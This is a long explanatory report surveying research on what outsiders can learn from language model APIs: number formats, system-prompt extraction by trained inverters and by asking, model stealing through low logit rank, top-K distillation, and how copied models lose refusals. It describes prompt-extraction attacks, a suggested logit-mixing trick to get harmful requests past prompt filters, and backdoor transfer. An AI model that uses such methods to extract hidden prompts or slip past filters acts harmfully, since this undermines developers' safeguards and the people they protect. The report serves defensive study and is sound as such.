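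Log-probabilities are consistent with a number format if adding the same constant to each gives values that the format can represent. Suppose a model could store its logits only as whole numbers. The logits 2, 1 and 0 give log-probabilities of −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408, and adding 0.408 to each gives the whole numbers 0, −1 and −2. If the log-probabilities had been −0.408, −1.250 and −2.731, no constant would have made all three whole. The same test works with real formats, whose representable values are closer together near zero. In one example from the researchers, adding 3.137399 to −1.012399, −2.371774 and −3.793649 gives 2.125, 0.765625 and −0.65625, all of which BF16 can represent exactly.

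Trying all of the more than four billion possible FP32 constants would take hours, so the researchers narrowed the search. A BF16 logit can take only 65,536 values, so the first log-probability leaves at most 65,536 candidates for the constant. Checking these against the other 19 log-probabilities eliminates the wrong ones within milliseconds. The program tries the coarsest format first and reports FP32 if nothing coarser fits. A BF16 number has about a one in 32 chance of also fitting an 8-bit grid, so the chance that all 20 fit by accident is around one in 10³⁰.

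Unlike the ellipse test, this experiment used commercial services. The researchers sent each model 100 simple prompts and asked for the top 20 log-probabilities of one token:

| Inferred format of the logits | Models, with the share of prompts giving that result |
|---|---|
| FP32 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (all 100%) |
| BF16 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini (all 100%), GPT-4.1 nano (98%), GPT-4o (97%) |

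OpenAI seems to have switched formats with GPT-4o. The few disagreements came from logits far from zero, where the BF16 grid is so coarse that its values can also fit another format. The same problem appeared in a test on GPT-Neo-125M, an open-weight model whose logits the researchers had rounded themselves, where the method confused one 8-bit format with the other in 11% of cases. Using several prompts usually resolves the ambiguity, because one of them eventually produces a value that fits only the true format.

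The researchers could not check their findings against the providers' records. The BF16 results are more convincing than the FP32 results, because values are very unlikely to line up on a coarse grid by chance. An FP32 result only means that the program found no coarser grid. If the software had rescaled BF16 logits at full precision before computing the probabilities, the program would have reported FP32. The method also identifies only the format of the logits, and a model can store its weights in another format.

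Random noise defeats the search because it moves each log-probability by a different amount, so no single constant can shift them all back onto the grid. The published program accepts values within 0.00001 of a grid point, so noise of 0.0001 would break it while changing each probability by only about a hundredth of a percent. A provider would need to add the same noise whenever someone repeats a query, or an outsider could average it away.

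Knowing the number format is of little use to an attacker, because it does not directly affect refusals, but it might be more useful to a customer. A sudden change in format could show that the provider had switched to a cheaper way of running the model.

### Recovering hidden prompts

A developer who builds a product on a language model usually places instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's message. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), the system prompt sets the model's role, safety policies, output format and rules for using tools, and developers typically hide it from users.

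The model computes each token's probability from all the text so far, including any hidden prompt. If that prompt asks for answers in the style of a pirate, the probability of "Arr" goes up even when the model chooses another word. An outsider can look for such changes in the log-probabilities and use them to infer the prompt.

In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a second model, an inverter, to recover a target model's hidden instructions. They gave the target model about two million known instructions, recorded the log-probabilities at each step of its replies, and trained the inverter to predict each instruction from that record. The inverter could then guess prompts that were not in its training data.

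An earlier method, Logit2Text, used the complete distribution for only the first token of a reply, because complete distributions are hard to collect and store. Nazir and colleagues compressed them using the same linear structure that reveals a model's width. They took the log-probabilities of a fixed set of tokens, with slightly more tokens than the hidden width, and subtracted a reference token's log-probability from each. This cancels the shared constant, so each difference is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the internal vector. In the toy model, the difference between "Sorry" and "The" is y, and the difference between "Well" and "The" is 2y − x, so these two differences determine the internal vector (x, y). The inverter can learn to use the differences directly, so it doesn't need the output layer.

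For GPT-3.5-turbo, this would reduce the log-probabilities needed per token from 100,277 to about 4,600. An attacker could then cover 21 tokens of a reply with the number of log-probabilities that Logit2Text uses for one. The extra tokens help because models tend to echo their prompts as they generate a reply. In one example, the inverter could not recover the word "afraid" from a hidden prompt until the reply reached the word "fear".

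The researchers tested the method on three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of prompts that the inverter recovered word for word after training on 16 tokens of each reply and seeing 32 in the test:

| Target model | Prompts like those in training | Requests for code | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (base model) | 51.2% | 48.1% | 35.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
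| Llama 3 Instruct | 32.6% | 21.6% | 5.1% |

With longer replies, the rates for Llama 2 Chat rose to 51.1%, 60.5% and 13.0%, compared with 23.4%, 16.9% and 6.6% for the best earlier methods. Many of the incorrect results were close to the original. For example, when the original was a request to fix and tidy some Python code, the inverter produced a request to make code more readable.

The inverter works well only on the model it was trained for. When the researchers applied the Llama 2 Chat inverter to Mistral 7B, it scored 37.7 out of 100 for overlap with the true prompts, while a method that reads only text scored 61.0. An attacker would therefore want to train a new inverter for each target. Training on two million prompts, with 16 tokens each and 4,600 log-probabilities per token, requires almost 150 billion log-probabilities. Collecting that many is manageable with an open-weight model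 but seems impractical through an API that returns five or 20 at a time. Nazir and colleagues designed their attack to fit what OpenAI's API allowed, but did not report recovering a prompt from a commercial model's log-probabilities. They add that a provider can block the attack by removing logit bias.

### System prompts and the safety rules in them

System prompts proved much harder to recover than the ordinary user prompts behind the rates above. On two public collections of system prompts, the inverter scored 38.3 and 34.1 for overlap, compared with 88.9 on prompts like those in its training. Extra training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 50.7 and 43.7. Nazir and colleagues suspect that the chat model's training discourages it from revealing system prompts. At these scores, an attacker would learn many of the words in a system prompt but could easily miss a "not"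 or an exception.

Text alone can reveal as much about a hidden prompt as log-probabilities can. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared Logit2Text with Output2Prompt, which reads only text, on 500 artificial system prompts for Llama 2 Chat. Neither method recovered any prompt exactly, but Output2Prompt's guesses were much closer in meaning. It probably benefited from having several replies for each prompt.

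Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained an inverter to recover user prompts by reading one reply backwards and predicting the tokens that came before it. It recovered 65% of 100 short prompts exactly from a very small Qwen chat model, but only 17% from Llama 2 Chat. It recovered 35% from the base version of the Qwen model, so instruction training evidently doesn't always make prompts harder to recover.

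Attackers often don't need an inverter, because they can persuade a model to repeat its system prompt. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a survey of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT, which found that 92.2% were vulnerable to this. *Just Ask* (2026), which used AI agents to question leading models through ordinary API access, concludes that "prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology." Withholding log-probabilities blocks one way of recovering the system prompt but doesn't prevent this easier one.

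Some developers put safety rules in a hidden prompt. A pharmacy's prompt, for example, might tell its chatbot to refuse questions about lethal doses and to send anyone who mentions self-harm to a helpline. An outsider who recovers these rules learns what the developer was worried about and can look for dangerous requests that the wording doesn't cover. The outsider can also paste the rules into another chatbot's prompt.

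The other chatbot's response to the recovered rules depends on its own training. A base model treats the rules as text to continue, and might add a few more. A model trained to follow instructions may well obey them, but it learned to do so from its own developer. The recovered text contains none of the changes that safety training made to the first model's weights, so copying it doesn't give the outsider a model that enforces the rules.

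Reading the rules does not switch them off. The original chatbot still has them in its prompt and keeps whatever safety training it received before the pharmacy wrote them. To get a forbidden answer, the outsider has to make the model disobey, which security researchers call jailbreaking. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* treats jailbreaking and prompt extraction as separate goals and notes that success at one does not establish success at the other. A developer can reasonably keep safety rules in a system prompt if they would still work after every user had read them.

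## How much of a model can be learned from its probabilities

A working copy of a model has to write what the original would write, over whole texts and after prompts that nobody has tried. Knowing the model's output layer, number format or hidden prompt does not give an outsider such a copy. Theorists have proved that complete log-probabilities are enough to build one under certain assumptions, but the method is infeasible in practice. Commercial interfaces return a handful of log-probabilities at most, and a student model trained on those alone may gain very little of its teacher's ability.

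### A pattern that extends beyond the next token

The linear pattern that reveals a model's hidden width concerns only the next token. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for a similar pattern in everything the model might write afterwards.

The extended logit matrix is a table with a row for each history, the text a model has read so far. Each column pairs a possible continuation with a candidate for the token after it. The entry is that token's logit after the model has read the history and the continuation, minus the average logit. A model has logit rank d if no such table has a rank above d, whatever histories and continuations it contains.

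In the four-token toy model, the response to prompt 3 was twice the response to prompt 1 plus the response to prompt 2. Suppose that whenever the text continues with "Well", the model swaps the two numbers in its internal vector. The three vectors become (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 2), and the new logits for "Sorry", "Well", "Sure" and "The" still obey the same recipe:

2 × (0, 1, 1, −1) + (1, 0, 1, 1) = (1, 2, 3, −1)

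If every token changes the vector through a fixed matrix in this way, the recipe still holds after any continuation, and the toy model has a logit rank of two. Golowich and colleagues proved that a model has an exactly low logit rank if and only if it works this way, with one matrix for each token and position.

Real language models have nonlinear steps between one token and the next, so a recipe that holds at one token isn't guaranteed to hold at the next. The researchers therefore measured the pattern in open-weight models with one to seven billion parameters, from the OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba families. Their largest tables had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations. To save memory, they kept only 50 candidate tokens for each continuation.

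The singular values declined gradually, with the i-th value roughly proportional to 1/i^α, rather than dropping suddenly as they do at a model's hidden width. Real models therefore have a low logit rank only approximately. The exponent α was slightly above one half for most of the tables, and 0.536 for OLMo-7B. When α is above one half, a fixed rank is enough for a given accuracy however large the table grows, but when α is below one half, the necessary rank grows with the table. An untrained OLMo-1B had an exponent of 0.374, so exponents above one half seem to come from training.

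The pattern lets someone produce a reply to one prompt from the model's responses to other prompts. Golowich and colleagues expressed a passage from Wikipedia as a mixture of other texts whose tokens they had scrambled into nonsense. They then queried OLMo-1B on the nonsense, mixed the resulting logits and sampled a continuation one token at a time. Over 15 tokens, their method came closer to the model's real probabilities than an earlier checkpoint of the same model did.

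They suggest that an attacker might use this trick to get a harmful request past a filter that screens prompts. They didn't test this, and their experiment would not have evaded such a filter, because finding the right mixture took queries that contained the target text. They expect that an attacker could use a different model to find the mixture. Even then, the method approximates the attacked model's own reply to the request, so a model trained to refuse that request would presumably still refuse.

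### Learning a whole model from queries

If a few histories determine the logits after all the others, an outsider may be able to learn the model from a manageable number of them. Liu and Moitra (2024) had already proved something similar for simpler models in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*. They considered a table of probabilities instead of logits, where each entry is the probability of a complete continuation after a given history. They proved that if this table has a low rank, an outsider can copy the model in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the rank, the vocabulary, the text length and the desired accuracy rather than exponentially.

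The algorithm needs no log-probabilities. The outsider sends the beginning of a text and receives a randomly sampled continuation. The theorem covers every hidden Markov model, a classic type of text model that moves between a limited number of hidden states.

A theorem that assumes a low-rank table of probabilities doesn't cover modern language models, because their tables are far from low rank. A likely continuation of a bread recipe, for example, has practically no chance of appearing after the opening of a patent application. The rows for different histories hardly overlap, so no row is a mixture of the others. Tables of logits are close to low rank, so a theorem about logits is more relevant.

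*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that an outsider can learn a model with approximately low logit rank in polynomial time. The proof assumes that the interface accepts any text and returns the log-probability of every possible next token.

Collecting samples of the model's text would not be enough to learn the model. Even a model with a logit rank of two can write a string of random bits followed by one more bit that usually indicates whether a secret subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method can find the subset from such examples. Someone who can choose the string and read the probabilities can find it easily, because flipping a bit changes the prediction only if its position is in the subset.

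The algorithm starts with a few trial continuations. It samples many histories and selects a small basis from them, so that the logits after almost any other history are a mixture of the basis logits. To generate text, it calculates the mixture for the text so far and uses it to find the next token's probabilities. It also checks its mixtures against the real model on continuations outside the trial set. When a mixture fails on a continuation, the algorithm adds that continuation to the set and starts again. Each failure reveals a direction that the set had missed, and a model of rank d has only about d such directions at each position, so the failures eventually stop.

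Small errors in the mixtures could multiply with every token and ruin a long text. Liu and Moitra's earlier method corrects the mixture at each step, but the correction relies on a property that logits lack. Golowich and colleagues instead recalculate the mixtures for all earlier positions together at each step and limit how large the weights can become.

The imitation consists of stored logits and a procedure for mixing them, with none of the original's weights. The researchers tried a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, their copy produced readable but odd sentences, including one about an upset baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

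### Why polynomial time can still be unaffordable

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem allows for this many queries:

T¹³ · d⁴ · V⁴ / ε⁴

T is the length of the texts in tokens, d is the logit rank and V is the vocabulary size. The permitted error, ε, is a total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the copy and the original assign to the same event. For texts of 100 tokens, a rank of 1,000, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 10⁶² queries. Doubling the text length multiplies that number by 8,192. The formula is an upper limit for one algorithm, and a practical method might need far fewer queries, but the formula does not give a number that an attacker could feasibly make.

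The theorem also assumes a much closer fit to low rank than anyone has measured. Its guarantee requires the average error of a rank-d approximation to be below about 1/d^9.5, but the error measured on a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model shrank only as 1/d^0.1. At a rank of 1,000, 1/d^9.5 is about 3 × 10⁻²⁹ and 1/d^0.1 is about 0.5. Halving the measured error would require a rank about a thousand times higher. The researchers present this gap as an open problem, and until someone closes it, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the models that motivated it.

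The theorem also requires more access than commercial APIs are known to offer. Repeated sampling is a poor substitute, because a token whose logit is 20 below the top one appears less than once in 400 million samples. Raising the temperature to 20, where an API allows it, would shrink that gap to 1 and make the token appear often. Golowich and colleagues point out this workaround but leave open whether sampling would be enough without it.

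A copy that met the guarantee could still lack particular skills. The error is an average over texts that the model would write from scratch, and the prompts an outsider cares about may be rare among them. If one in a million of these texts begins with a request for a dangerous recipe, a copy could answer every such request wrongly and add only a millionth to its error.

The theorem matters mainly because it shows that, in principle, copying a language model through its API is not as hard as breaking a code if the model has a truly low logit rank and the interface returns every log-probability. The number of queries that copying requires and the limits on what each query returns protect commercial models.

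### What a top-K interface leaves open

A top-K interface hides the probabilities of most of the vocabulary, so many different distributions are consistent with any one response. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, call these distributions the identified set and measure its width as the total variation distance between the two that are furthest apart.

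Their main formula applies to an interface that reveals the K highest logits but not the sum that converts them into probabilities. Every hidden token must have a logit no higher than the lowest one revealed, and nothing else is known about it. The width is then

U_K = (V − K) · e^τ / (Z + (V − K) · e^τ)

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, τ is the lowest revealed logit, and Z is the sum of the exponentials of the revealed logits. The formula gives the largest share of the total probability that the hidden tokens could hold.

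In a vocabulary of five tokens, an interface might reveal two, with weights (exponentiated logits) of 8 and 2. Each of the three hidden tokens can have any weight from 0 to 2. If all three have a weight of 0, the revealed tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%. If all three have a weight of 2, the total weight is 16, so the revealed tokens have probabilities of 50% and 12.5%, and each hidden token has a probability of 12.5%. The hidden tokens' combined probability can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 6/16, so U_K is 0.375.

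An attacker who must make one guess can hedge between these extremes. Reserving about 14.6% of the total probability for the hidden tokens, split equally among them, gives a KL divergence of 0.158 whichever extreme is true. Reserving any other amount gives a higher divergence for one of the extremes. Nie and colleagues use this calculation to set a minimum on the worst-case error of any method that uses only the one response.

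The uncertainty is much smaller if the interface returns actual probabilities. Suppose it returns 0.76 and 0.19 for the same two tokens. The ratio is still four to one, but the probabilities add up to 0.95, so the caller knows that the three hidden tokens share exactly 0.05. The caller still doesn't know how that 0.05 is divided, so the width is now 0.05, the distance between giving all of it to one hidden token and giving all of it to another.

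Nie and colleagues calculated both widths for a version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. With K = 20, U_K averaged 0.908 over 3,200 positions, while the hidden tail averaged 0.176. Raising K to 100 reduced U_K only to 0.809. U_K stays high because the formula allows for all of the roughly 150,000 hidden tokens being as likely as the least likely displayed token, which no real model comes close to. The APIs that return log-probabilities reveal the size of the tail, so 0.176 is the more relevant figure for them.

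Knowing the teacher's base model can narrow the set further. If an attacker assumes that later training raised no hidden token's logit by more than 1, the average U_K falls from 0.908 to 0.492. That assumption was wrong for this teacher, whose training had changed the logits a lot. Even a limit of 5, which lowers U_K only to 0.752, failed at 21% of positions.

An outsider who has the output layer can do better by using the shortcut from Finlayson and colleagues to calculate the hidden log-probabilities from a few thousand visible ones. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, tested this on seven open-weight models with widths from 2,048 to 8,192. With one more log-probability than the model's width, they reconstructed the complete distribution almost perfectly for all seven. For a model with a width of 4,096, that means 4,097 log-probabilities,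 about 200 times as many as a top-20 interface shows without logit bias.

### Training a student on a truncated distribution

Training a student on top-K values requires some way of handling the missing tokens, and the obvious choices work badly. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch with a three-billion-parameter teacher. They varied how many of the teacher's probabilities each student received and measured how well the students predicted web text.

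Students given the teacher's top 25 tokens or fewer did worse than a student with no teacher. With 50 tokens, distillation closed 5% of the gap between having no teacher and having the teacher's full distribution, and with 300 tokens it closed 77%. The tail of the distribution evidently matters more for language models than it did for the image classifiers of Jagielski and colleagues.

Much of the damage came from treating the hidden tokens as impossible. In the five-token example, this turns 0.76 and 0.19 into 0.80 and 0.20 and gives the rest zero, so the student becomes overconfident. Anshumann and colleagues improved the results by adding a "ghost token" that stands for the whole tail. The student then learns that the tail totals 0.05, but not how to divide it. With 50 revealed tokens, this closed 59% of the gap instead of 5%. A caller with ordinary log-probabilities could do the same,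 since the tail's total can be calculated from them.

Khanbayov and Kurban analysed a common shortcut that rescales both the teacher's and the student's top-K probabilities to add up to 1 before comparing them. If the teacher's probabilities for two visible tokens are in a four-to-one ratio, a student that gives them 0.40 and 0.10 counts as a perfect match, even though half of its probability is on tokens to which the teacher gives little. Training on this comparison alone does not penalise that error. In one of their tests, with K = 256, the teacher's probability outside the top K averaged 0.022. The student's grew to 0.078, compared with 0.047 for a student trained on the full distribution.

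They add that the practical effect was smaller than that of choosing a different teacher-student pair, and that researchers disagree about the harm. Several of the studies they review found truncation harmless or even helpful.

The best method in the experiments by Anshumann and colleagues drew tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities, rather than taking the top ones, and trained the student on how often each came up. With an average of 12 different tokens per position, this student matched one trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities. Random draws occasionally include rare tokens, so on average they represent the tail accurately, whereas a top-K list always leaves it out.

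An outsider could collect the same kind of data from a text-only interface by sampling repeatedly, but this would take many queries for every position in the training text.

### Copying a skill from top-K values, full logits or text

Most people who copy a model want its abilities and have little need to match the probabilities of unlikely tokens accurately. Nie and colleagues tested how well one skill transfers under different kinds of access. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, which raised its score on new problems from 4.0% to 44.6%. This trained model was the teacher. Each student started as the original Qwen3-0.6B, without the GSM8K training, and learned from the teacher.

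They scored the students by the share of the added skill that they recovered:

recovery = (student − base) / (teacher − base)

For example, a student that solved 8.8% of the problems had gained 4.8 of a possible 40.6 points, a recovery of 11.8%. The researchers repeated the experiment with MBPP, a set of short Python exercises on which training had raised the teacher's score from 2.0% to 29.0%.

| What the student learned from | Score in mathematics | Skill recovered in mathematics | Skill recovered in programming |
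|---|---|---|---|
| Top-20 values | 8.8% | 11.8% | 46.3% |
| Full logits | 26.9% | 56.5% | 44.4% |
| The teacher's written answers | 43.0% | 96.1% | 100% |

In mathematics, full logits helped the student far more than top-20 values did, and 2,000 written solutions helped far more than either. In programming, full logits had no advantage over the top 20, since the two-point difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Nie and colleagues suggest that a student needs to see the reasoning steps to learn mathematics, but can learn more of the programming skill from the prompts.

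Plain text taught more than complete probabilities, even though each token contains less information than the distribution behind it, because the student trained on text saw whole solutions. The students trained on logits saw only the teacher's predictions for the tokens in the mathematics questions, not for any solutions. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of more detail at each position with the effect of seeing worked answers.

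This limits the relevance of the 11.8% to providers. Customers of a commercial API that offers log-probabilities also get the text of the answer and could train on both. When Nie and colleagues combined written solutions with logits, the student recovered 102.6% of the skill, which is indistinguishable from full recovery given the variation between runs. An attacker could also build up a solution from log-probabilities alone by sampling a token, adding it to the prompt and querying again. Returning only the top 20 values would not stop either approach.

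The low score for top-20 values also depends on the training method. A student trained on Wikipedia text with no teacher recovered 8.4%, so the teacher's top-20 values on mathematics questions added little or nothing. But a student trained with a cruder method on the teacher's top-20 values for Wikipedia text recovered 27.8%. A determined attacker would try several methods and keep the best.

### Why a close match can miss the skill

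Some students matched the teacher's probabilities very closely but recovered little of its mathematical skill. The researchers measured the match by how much the KL divergence between teacher and student fell, compared with the student that had no teacher. A student trained on full logits from Wikipedia text reduced the divergence by 96.9% but recovered only 15.3% of the skill. On mathematics questions, full logits reduced it by 99.0% and top-20 values by 98.4%, but the student trained on full logits recovered nearly five times as much of the skill.

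One reason is that the researchers measured the divergence on Wikipedia text. Two models can predict similar continuations of an encyclopedia article but differ in how they solve a problem. The choice of training text had a large effect for the same reason. Switching the training text from Wikipedia to mathematics questions raised the recovery of the student with full logits from 15.3% to 56.5%.

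Even on the right text, a low average divergence can hide large differences at the tokens that matter. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens and depends on one of them, such as the choice between adding and multiplying. The teacher gives the correct choice a probability of 90%, and the student gives it 30%. If they agree everywhere else, the divergence is 0.79 at that token and 0.008 on average. That average would be lower than any in the mathematics experiment, even though the student would fail most of the problems. Khanbayov and Kurban cite a study of models that use software tools, in which truncation kept 99.99% of the probability but lost tokens that were critical to the model's decisions.

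Mistakes also accumulate, because a model continues from whatever it has already written. A student that gets each step right 98% of the time completes only 67% of 20-step solutions without an error. Training on the teacher's predictions about a question gives the student no practice at those steps.

A student can match the teacher's distribution poorly and still gain a useful skill. The cruder top-20 method that recovered 27.8% left the student further from the teacher's distribution than a student trained without a teacher. In a related comparison, the same method agreed with the teacher's most likely token 81.0% of the time, while a method with much lower divergence agreed 75.9% of the time. Always picking the most likely token, as in the mathematics test, benefits from that agreement and avoids the distorted probabilities of less likely tokens. Anshumann and colleagues saw something similar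 in a larger student. Training on the top 12 tokens made it worse at predicting text than a student with no teacher, but better on standard benchmarks.

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that researchers too often assume a student model has kept an ability because it matches the teacher on one measure. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about properties such as social bias, which can change during distillation while ordinary test scores stay the same. A general measure of similarity could also miss changes in how the student responds to harmful requests that the teacher would refuse.

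The percentages from Nie and colleagues may not apply to commercial models. The researchers measured skill recovery in a single small model, with three runs of each method, and started every student from the teacher's own base model. Each student therefore already had the teacher's design and general knowledge, and had to learn only what the extra training added. Someone copying a secret model would normally have to start from a different base model.

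A further test hints that matching a teacher is harder for a smaller student. Nie and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher and a 0.6-billion-parameter student, both from the Qwen3 family, and measured only how well the student matched the teacher's distribution. Top-20 values gave no improvement over having no teacher, and full logits removed just 8.4% of the divergence. With two Llama teachers and students of the same size, the better top-20 method had removed 54% and 40%. The researchers did not measure skills in any of these further tests, so how much ability passes between models of different sizes or families remains an open question.

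## Whether refusals survive when a model is copied

A student can match its teacher closely on ordinary text without copying its refusals, because such text contains few requests that a model should refuse. In experiments, students often answer more harmful requests after distillation than before. When the training prompts were harmless, the increase ranged from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points, though in some other experiments distillation made the student safer. These results only partly support AI companies' argument that copies of their models lack the originals' safeguards.

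A copy could lack safeguards for three reasons. The student's training data may contain no refusals, because the copier sent the teacher only harmless prompts. Training on the teacher's outputs may have overwritten refusals that the student had learned from its own developer's training. Or the teacher's provider may have screened prompts and replies with separate software, so that the refusals never came from the teacher itself. The remedies are, respectively, to add harmful prompts to the training data, to repeat the student's safety training afterwards, and to build new filters, so someone who wanted a safe copy would need to know which reason applied.

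### Copying from harmless prompts

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, copied a model without sending it any prompts it should refuse. They sent 48,000 medical questions from public collections to Meditron-7B, an open-weight medical model that stood in for a commercial one. For about $12, they trained LLaMA-3 8B on the text of 25,000 of the answers, without log-probabilities.

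The researchers tested all three models on harmful medical requests, such as one for a fake prescription. The copy gave unsafe answers to 86% of them, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for LLaMA-3 before the training. The copier had sampled no refusals, which explains why the training didn't make LLaMA-3 safer, but not why it made it less safe.

The rise from 46% has two possible explanations. Jahan and Sun call the original LLaMA-3 an "untuned base model", and base models often continue the text of a dangerous request instead of answering it. Its lower rate may therefore have come from unhelpfulness, in which case learning to answer medical questions made it more dangerous without overwriting any refusals. If the original model did have safety training, the new training undid much of it. The teacher was also a poor example, since it gave unsafe answers to two thirds of the requests.

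Research on backdoors gives cleaner evidence that sampling matters. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a particular word or phrase triggers. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) reports that most existing backdoors don't pass to a student model during distillation on harmless data, because their triggers rarely occur in that data. Refusals are similar in that harmful requests trigger them and harmless training data contains no such requests.

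The best-known copies with weak safeguards came from a developer distilling its own model. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models it had trained on about 800,000 text samples from its large reasoning model, R1. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes two of them, built on the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. R1's training included a safety stage that used 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, but DeepSeek documented no such stage for the small models.

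*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a distilled R1 model had lost some of its original safety in every test. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) measured this loss across the whole series. Extra safety training then made the models safer than the ones they had started from, with no notable loss of reasoning ability. The gap was therefore fairly easy to close, but the results don't show whether the distilled models lacked examples of refusals or lost refusals they once had.

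### Training that overwrites refusals

To detect overwriting, researchers need a student that refuses harmful requests before distillation. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, used three aligned students from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, each with a larger aligned teacher from the same family. They trained the students on Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers and no deliberately harmful requests. The training gave equal weight to Dolly's answers and the teacher's probabilities.

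The researchers also varied the prompt template, the format that wraps each instruction. They compared a chat template, which adds special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, with the same text without the markers. All the main tests used the chat template, as a deployed chatbot would.

The table gives the percentage of requests that each student answered from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two public collections of harmful requests. The last column shows students trained on Dolly in the chat format without a teacher.

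| Student and test | Before | Distilled, no markers | Distilled, chat template | No teacher, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
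| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |

Distillation with the chat template weakened refusals in every case, by 4 to 35 percentage points. On two other collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, the effect was at most about 8 points. The student models already refused some requests before distillation and refused fewer after learning harmless tasks, which supports the explanation that distillation overwrites existing refusals.

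As the last column shows, training on Dolly alone weakened refusals as much as distillation did for Qwen on both tests and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. The teacher's probabilities made things clearly worse only on HarmBench, for LLaMA and to a lesser extent for Gemma. Much of the loss therefore seems to be a side effect of further training of any kind, and could happen without any copying.

Budathoki and colleagues also looked for the change inside the models. Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal vectors. Researchers estimate this refusal direction by subtracting the average vector for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They compare two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. After distillation without the markers,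 the students' refusal directions had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the originals. After distillation with the chat template, the similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for LLaMA.

LLaMA answered 39.8% of the HarmBench requests when both the teacher and the student used the chat template. It answered 13.4% when only the student used it and 11.4% when only the teacher did, both close to the original 12.2%. Gemma showed the same pattern on SORRY-Bench. The researchers conclude that the student's template matters most, but their results suggest that the combination does.

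They suggest training without the markers and deploying with them, but this protects less than it appears to. When they tested the students without the markers, the Gemma student that had trained that way answered 41.0% of the SORRY-Bench requests, up from 19.9% before distillation. The LLaMA and Qwen students also got worse on that test, by 15 and 13 points. Much of the damage from training in one format evidently appears in that format, so a test in the other format would miss it. Anyone who holds a copy's weights can choose the format. The students that trained without markers also learned less. Gemma's score for following instructions rose by 1.3 points instead of 7.8.

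### Copying the refusals themselves

If copies lacked safeguards only because the copier had sampled no refusals, adding refusals to the training data would fix this. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to a commercial teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, and trained three aligned student models on its replies. The training data contained only text, because o1-mini did not offer log-probabilities.

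The teacher gave unsafe replies to only 3.1% of the prompts in a separate multilingual test. All three students nevertheless got worse on that test:

| Student | Unsafe replies before | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The changes for Gemma and Qwen were large enough to distinguish from chance, but the change for Llama was not. The student models were trained on thousands of refusals, so a lack of examples can't explain the drop in refusals.

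Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the damage to "boundary replies", which made up about a third of the data. In these, o1-mini engaged with the prompt instead of simply declining, for example by discussing a sensitive episode in history with care or steering a role-play away from danger. A capable model can tell how far to go, but a small student may learn mainly to engage with such prompts. Training on simple refusals alone left Llama and Qwen safer than they had been at the start, and roughly halved Gemma's rate compared with training on all the data.

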